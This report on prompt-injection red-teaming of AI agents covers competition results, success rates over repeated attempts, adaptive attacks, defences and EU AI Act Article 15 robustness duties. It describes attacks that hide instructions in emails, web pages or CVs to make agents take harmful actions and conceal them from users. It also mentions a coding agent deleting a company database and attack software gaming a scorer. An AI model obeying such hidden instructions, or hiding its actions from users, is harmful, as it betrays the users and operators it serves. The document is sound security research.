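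They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, which attracted more than 500 people. Contestants could watch the agent's actions but did not know which defence it had, if any. Every challenge was beaten by at least one contestant. In the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, the contestants between them succeeded in all and the search in 69%. However, this compares a large group with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

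### A public competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another competition, run by the security company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results. Contestants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceal it from the user in its final message.

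The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

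The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed list of attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is.

Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn. That seems too strong, because a more skilled attacker could do better than the average contestant.

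*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier, larger competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, a similar overall rate of about 3.4%.

### Results on newer models

Models have become much harder to attack since then. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) quotes results from a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

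A stronger attacker can still find weaknesses. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 16 attacking agents to work together. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. They had 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. They tried to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Because the action was harmless, the target could not pass the test just by recognizing dangerous actions.

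Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when the attackers used any of three Gemini Flash models. When the attackers used Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 320 attempts in only ten scenarios, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in one each.

The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences in these tests, so Google's products may do better. Models may also resist harmful requests more strongly than harmless ones. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Google's external defences active, a version of the attack using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six scenarios within 25 attempts. A publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in two.

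### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63% chance within 100.

Results from Gray Swan's benchmarks show that real attempts are not independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Schneier. The two sets may not be directly comparable.

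| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios and an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every scenario has a 1% chance, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. But if attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, 100 attempts at each will still break only one. An operator whose agent does that one task all day would then be vulnerable to every attempt. CAISI recommends looking at the results for individual tasks as well as the average, and testing repeated attempts.

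An attacker who learns can do better than the formula predicts. In Kurakin and colleagues' test of Gemini 4 Argon against itself, the first 150 attempts broke 13 scenarios, and the last 170 broke 21 of the remaining 87. At a constant success rate, those 170 attempts would have broken about 13.

The success rate per attempt can also mislead when people choose which attacks to submit. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter probably did not make the agent easier to attack. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so some may have submitted many versions of one that already worked.

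### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

One successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that a particular attacker did not find one within a particular budget. If Kurakin and colleagues had used only Flash models and stopped after 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon would have had a perfect score. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* also says that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

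The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in one test. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, by the 3/n rule. Willison (2026) argued that 6,000 failed attempts in a public challenge did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

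Successful attacks need checking too, because attacking software can learn to exploit the scoring. In the test of StruQ, the software raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without exposing a real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. An attack that works once may also fail when repeated, as some did when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model they had originally beaten.

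To judge a claim that a system resisted attack, a reader needs to know how the test was set up. These details can change the result considerably:

| What the tester should disclose | Example of the difference it can make |
|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge of the defence | Knowing how MELON worked raised attackers' success on Llama 3.3 from 76% to 95% |
| What the attacker could see | Seeing Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning lowered its resistance to a Flash attacker from 100% to 92% |
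| The attacker's ability | Replacing the Flash attacker with Gemini 4 Argon lowered the same model's resistance from 100% to 87% |
| The number of attempts | Increasing the limit from 150 to 320 lowered it from 87% to 66% |
| Whether the attacker could learn from earlier scenarios | Adding successful methods to a shared list lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 35% to 5% |

The tester should also disclose the time, computing power and money spent on the attack, which protections were on, and what counted as a success. Failure rates can also depend on the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat, but 3.77% of those hidden in material that agents processed.

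### Whether a beaten defence is still useful

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still stop less capable attackers and make attacks take more resources. Google DeepMind (2025) described this as its aim when it trained Gemini to resist prompt injection, because it accepted that no model would be completely immune. Nasr and colleagues also recommend filters as part of a broader defence, because filters can block unsophisticated attacks.

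In their data, some defences increased the number of attempts an attacker needed much more than others. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the search needed a median of 13 attempts to find a working attack. With Spotlighting it needed 14. With PIGuard the median was 46 in the scenarios where the search succeeded, and in 29% of scenarios it failed even after 800 attempts. But the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

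Whether having to work harder deters an attacker depends on what they can gain. If attempts are independent, lowering the success rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the average number needed from 100 to 1,000. That might discourage someone who wants to steal €480 once, but it is less likely to discourage someone who can develop an attack on their own copy of the agent and then use it on thousands of companies. Reuse is a realistic concern, since one family of nearly identical attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

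Making attacks harder is therefore more useful when a single success does limited damage. Willison credits training with making attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Testing a guarantee

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar designs, because most of their attacks depended on the agent taking an extra step, which CaMeL's fixed plan rules out. They suggest testing these designs on tasks where the data can legitimately affect what the agent does next.

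For such designs, testers could assume that an attacker controls the quarantined model and write its answers themselves, because the model's resistance to attack is not the main thing to measure. If any choice of answers produces a tool call that the policies should forbid, the interpreter or the policies contain a mistake. Testers would also need to check whether an attacker can change anything the planning model trusts, such as a tool's description, and repeat the tests whenever the code, policies or tools change.

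Some designs enforce their rules with ordinary code but use a language model to write them. Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make, can work this way. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attack. Five of them had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero, but only Progent among those five also withstood the adaptive one. That attack may not have targeted the part of Progent most likely to fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test aimed directly at the model that writes Progent's rules. Progent's developers had run such a test themselves, with a simulated user who approved every change to the rules, and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. These low rates measure how one model responded to particular attacks, so they provide less assurance than a rule fixed in code.

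## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The tests described so far were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require companies that supply certain "high-risk" AI systems to show that those systems can withstand faults and attacks. Article 15 sets out this duty but gives no minimum score, and the technical standards meant to supply the detail are late. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

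### What the text asks for

Article 15 begins by requiring high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

Paragraph 4 covers accidents. It requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people and other systems. This description fits agents well, since many of their failures start in a tool or a message. Paragraph 5 covers tampering, and requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

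Many of the designs and tests in earlier sections could help a provider meet these duties, but none of the duties comes with an agreed measure:

| Duty | Relevant designs and tests | What nobody has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand errors and faults | Repair by an orchestrator, undo, fault injection | Which faults a system must survive, and how often |
| Redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans | Separate backups, voting, safe stop | How independent the copies must be |
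| Control feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Records of where each memory came from | How much bias may remain |
| Resist unauthorised alteration | CaMeL, signed software, adaptive attacks | How skilled the attacker is, and how many attempts count |

Redundancy is optional under Article 15, which provides only that robustness "may be achieved" that way. The article also does not distinguish useful redundancy from useless redundancy. For example, seven copies of one model voting on an answer are redundant in the ordinary sense, but they may be barely more accurate than one copy.

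The rule on feedback loops aims to stop biased outputs from shaping later inputs in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. It is unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its model stays fixed but it saves notes and rereads them. Those notes can also carry biased outputs into later inputs, so a cautious provider would assume the rule applies.

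Paragraph 5 lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but not prompt injection. Its general duty almost certainly covers prompt injection, since a hidden instruction is an attempt to alter what the system does. The paragraph fits some other cases badly. No third party interfered with the agent at PocketOS, so only the rule on faults could have been relevant there. An employee who rewinds an agent to reuse a manager's approval is an authorised user, at least of the agent, and may not count as a third party.

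### When an agent is high-risk

An agent's purpose decides whether it is high-risk, and its degree of autonomy does not. An agent can fall into the category in two ways, each with its own starting date. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both:

| What makes the system high-risk | Examples | Old date | New date |
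|---|---|---|---|
| Its use is on the list in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| It is a safety component of a product under the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs outside assessment | Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The examples in the first row come from the National Law Review. Machinery used to belong in the second row, but the Omnibus moved it to its own regulation, which must include matching requirements by 2 August 2028.

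Article 15 does not cover many agents that can do serious financial damage, because their uses are not on the list of high-risk uses. It would not have covered the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, or an agent that pays a printing firm's invoices.

A system with a listed use falls outside the category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A feature that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on how to classify systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

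The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that describe which technologies an outside assessor is competent to examine, but the code does not make agents high-risk.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, which could take years. A recruitment agent, for example, qualifies if its provider sells it before 2 December 2027. Later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Agent developers often replace the underlying language model, which might well count as a significant change, so their exemption may be short. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

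### Who has to show compliance

The provider has the main responsibility. This is the company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. An employer that buys a recruitment agent is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. But if the employer uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The original developer must then help, for instance by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored that condition would have to produce the evidence alone, for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

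Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for most Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment. The only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor are biometric ones, such as face recognition. A product covered by Annex I follows the assessment procedure in its own product law, which may also require an outside assessor.

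After an AI system is sold, a national authority usually supervises it. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office supervises it instead when the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. For example, a national authority would supervise a start-up's recruitment agent that runs on another company's model, but the AI Office would supervise a similar agent made by the model's developer.

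The published text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex confirms that meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements does not establish that the system is accurate or can survive faults.

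### The missing standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to turn the Act's general duties into technical specifications. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. Authorities then have to prove that the system breaks the law. Providers may use other methods, but they do not get this presumption.

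The work has fallen behind schedule. The Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists five foundational standards, covering a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Robustness is one part of the trustworthiness framework. Three documents matter most here:

| Subject | State of the standard |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July 2026; harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
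| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft; public consultation ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| Robustness (EN 18229-5) | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces the finished standard, which covers how a provider organises its work. Digital Policy Alert records when it took effect as a harmonised standard. A company could follow it perfectly and still have no agreed way to decide how many tool failures its agent should survive. The robustness standard is meant to cover that question. The *AI trustworthiness framework* project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, shows that drafting began less than 16 months before the first deadline, so the drafters may well miss it.

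The cybersecurity draft is further along. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives the consultation dates. The draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), names indirect prompt injection, an attack that agents face and Article 15 does not name. Article 15 describes data poisoning as manipulation of training data, but the draft also counts manipulation of data that a system retrieves while in use. A false account number in an agent's memory would probably fit this wider definition.

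The draft also has sections on adversarial testing, including what the tester assumes the attacker knows. Its stated scope includes objective criteria for judging whether a measure is good enough, but red-team testing and acceptance criteria together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for detailed pass marks.

The draft does not cover ordinary computer security. The attacker in the Amazon Q incident used a stolen access token, and the agent at PocketOS used one with too many permissions. A provider could therefore implement every AI-specific measure in the draft and still leave such a token within an agent's reach, unless it also followed conventional security standards.

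### From duty to evidence: an agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives a recruiter a ranked shortlist. The Act lists this use as high-risk, and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply because ranking people by their work history involves profiling. The company is the provider and does the conformity assessment itself.

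*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes documented error rates and limits, reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, and cybersecurity tests. These are yes-or-no items that a provider could tick even with poor results, so useful evidence has to be more specific.

To measure the agent's accuracy, the company could ask experienced recruiters to judge a sample of applications, then report how often the agent rejected someone they considered qualified. It should report this separately for each kind of job, because a good average can hide a bad result for one kind.

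**Faults.** A likely fault is that the CV-reading software returns only the first page. The agent might then reject a qualified applicant without any error message. To test for this, the company could cut 300 complete CVs short and run them through the agent. Suppose the agent passes 291 to a recruiter as incomplete and scores the other nine as if they were complete, a silent failure rate of 3%. If an employer receives 10,000 applications and 2% arrive cut short, about six applicants will get a score based on an incomplete CV. Article 15 does not settle whether six is acceptable. The company could lower the number by using ordinary software to compare each file's page count with the text the agent received.

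Because a rejection email is hard to take back, a fail-safe plan could have the agent hold all rejections until a recruiter releases them. The agent could also stop ranking if too many files fail to load. As evidence that the plan works, the company could cause that failure in a test and confirm that no emails go out.

**Feedback loops.** Suppose the agent saves notes on who got hired and uses them in later rankings. If it initially favours graduates of one university, recruiters will see and hire more of them, and the notes will strengthen the preference. The company could rank the same applicants with and without the notes and measure how much the two rankings diverge over several simulated hiring rounds.

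**Tampering.** An applicant could hide a line in a CV that tells the agent to rank that person first. A design like CaMeL could stop hidden text from making the agent email other applicants' files to a stranger, but not from influencing the applicant's own score, because the score legitimately depends on the CV. The company would therefore have to test whether hidden text can change scores, using attackers who revise their texts after each result. A useful finding would be, for example, that attackers who knew the design got four of 100 unsuitable applicants onto the shortlist within 50 attempts per CV. A real applicant usually gets one attempt and never sees the score, but a text that works could spread quickly among applicants online.

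The company would put these results in its technical documentation, along with the versions of the model and software it tested. It would also need a plan for monitoring the agent after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. Because no outsider checks a recruitment system in advance, weak evidence might go unnoticed until an authority asks for it.

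### Guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal law with duties like those in Article 15, and its federal work on agent security standards consists mainly of guidance. In January 2026 CAISI, the government centre that helped analyse Gray Swan's attack competition, asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents. In February it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support voluntary, industry-led standards. CAISI's recommendations to test repeated attempts, and to look at individual tasks as well as the average, are more specific than anything in Article 15, but companies are free to ignore them unless something else, such as a law or a supply contract, makes them binding.

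### Is the wording too general?

Critics of general wording can point to terms such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", which two competent engineers could read very differently. One provider might test its agent with brief timeouts and a published list of attacks, another might use lasting faults and paid attackers, and both could declare that they comply. Customers could not compare the two, and a small company could not know in advance how much testing is enough. The EU's legislators accept part of this criticism in the Digital Omnibus, which gives the delayed standards as a reason for postponing the rules and warns of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" without timely guidance.

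The usual reply is that fixed technical rules would quickly become outdated. The draft cybersecurity standard reflects this view, describing techniques as still evolving and allowing a provider to use other measures if it can justify them in its documentation. The results on prompt injection strongly support the reply. If a 2024 law had required agents to resist a standard attack from AgentDojo, GPT-5 Mini would have passed with no defence, even though an adaptive search usually found an attack that worked against it.

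But this argument applies much less to fixed rules on disclosure than to fixed attacks and pass marks. Article 13 already requires the instructions for use to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A standard could also require providers to state which faults they injected, how long the faults lasted, what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had. This information would still be relevant after attacks changed, and it would let customers tell a serious test from a weak one.
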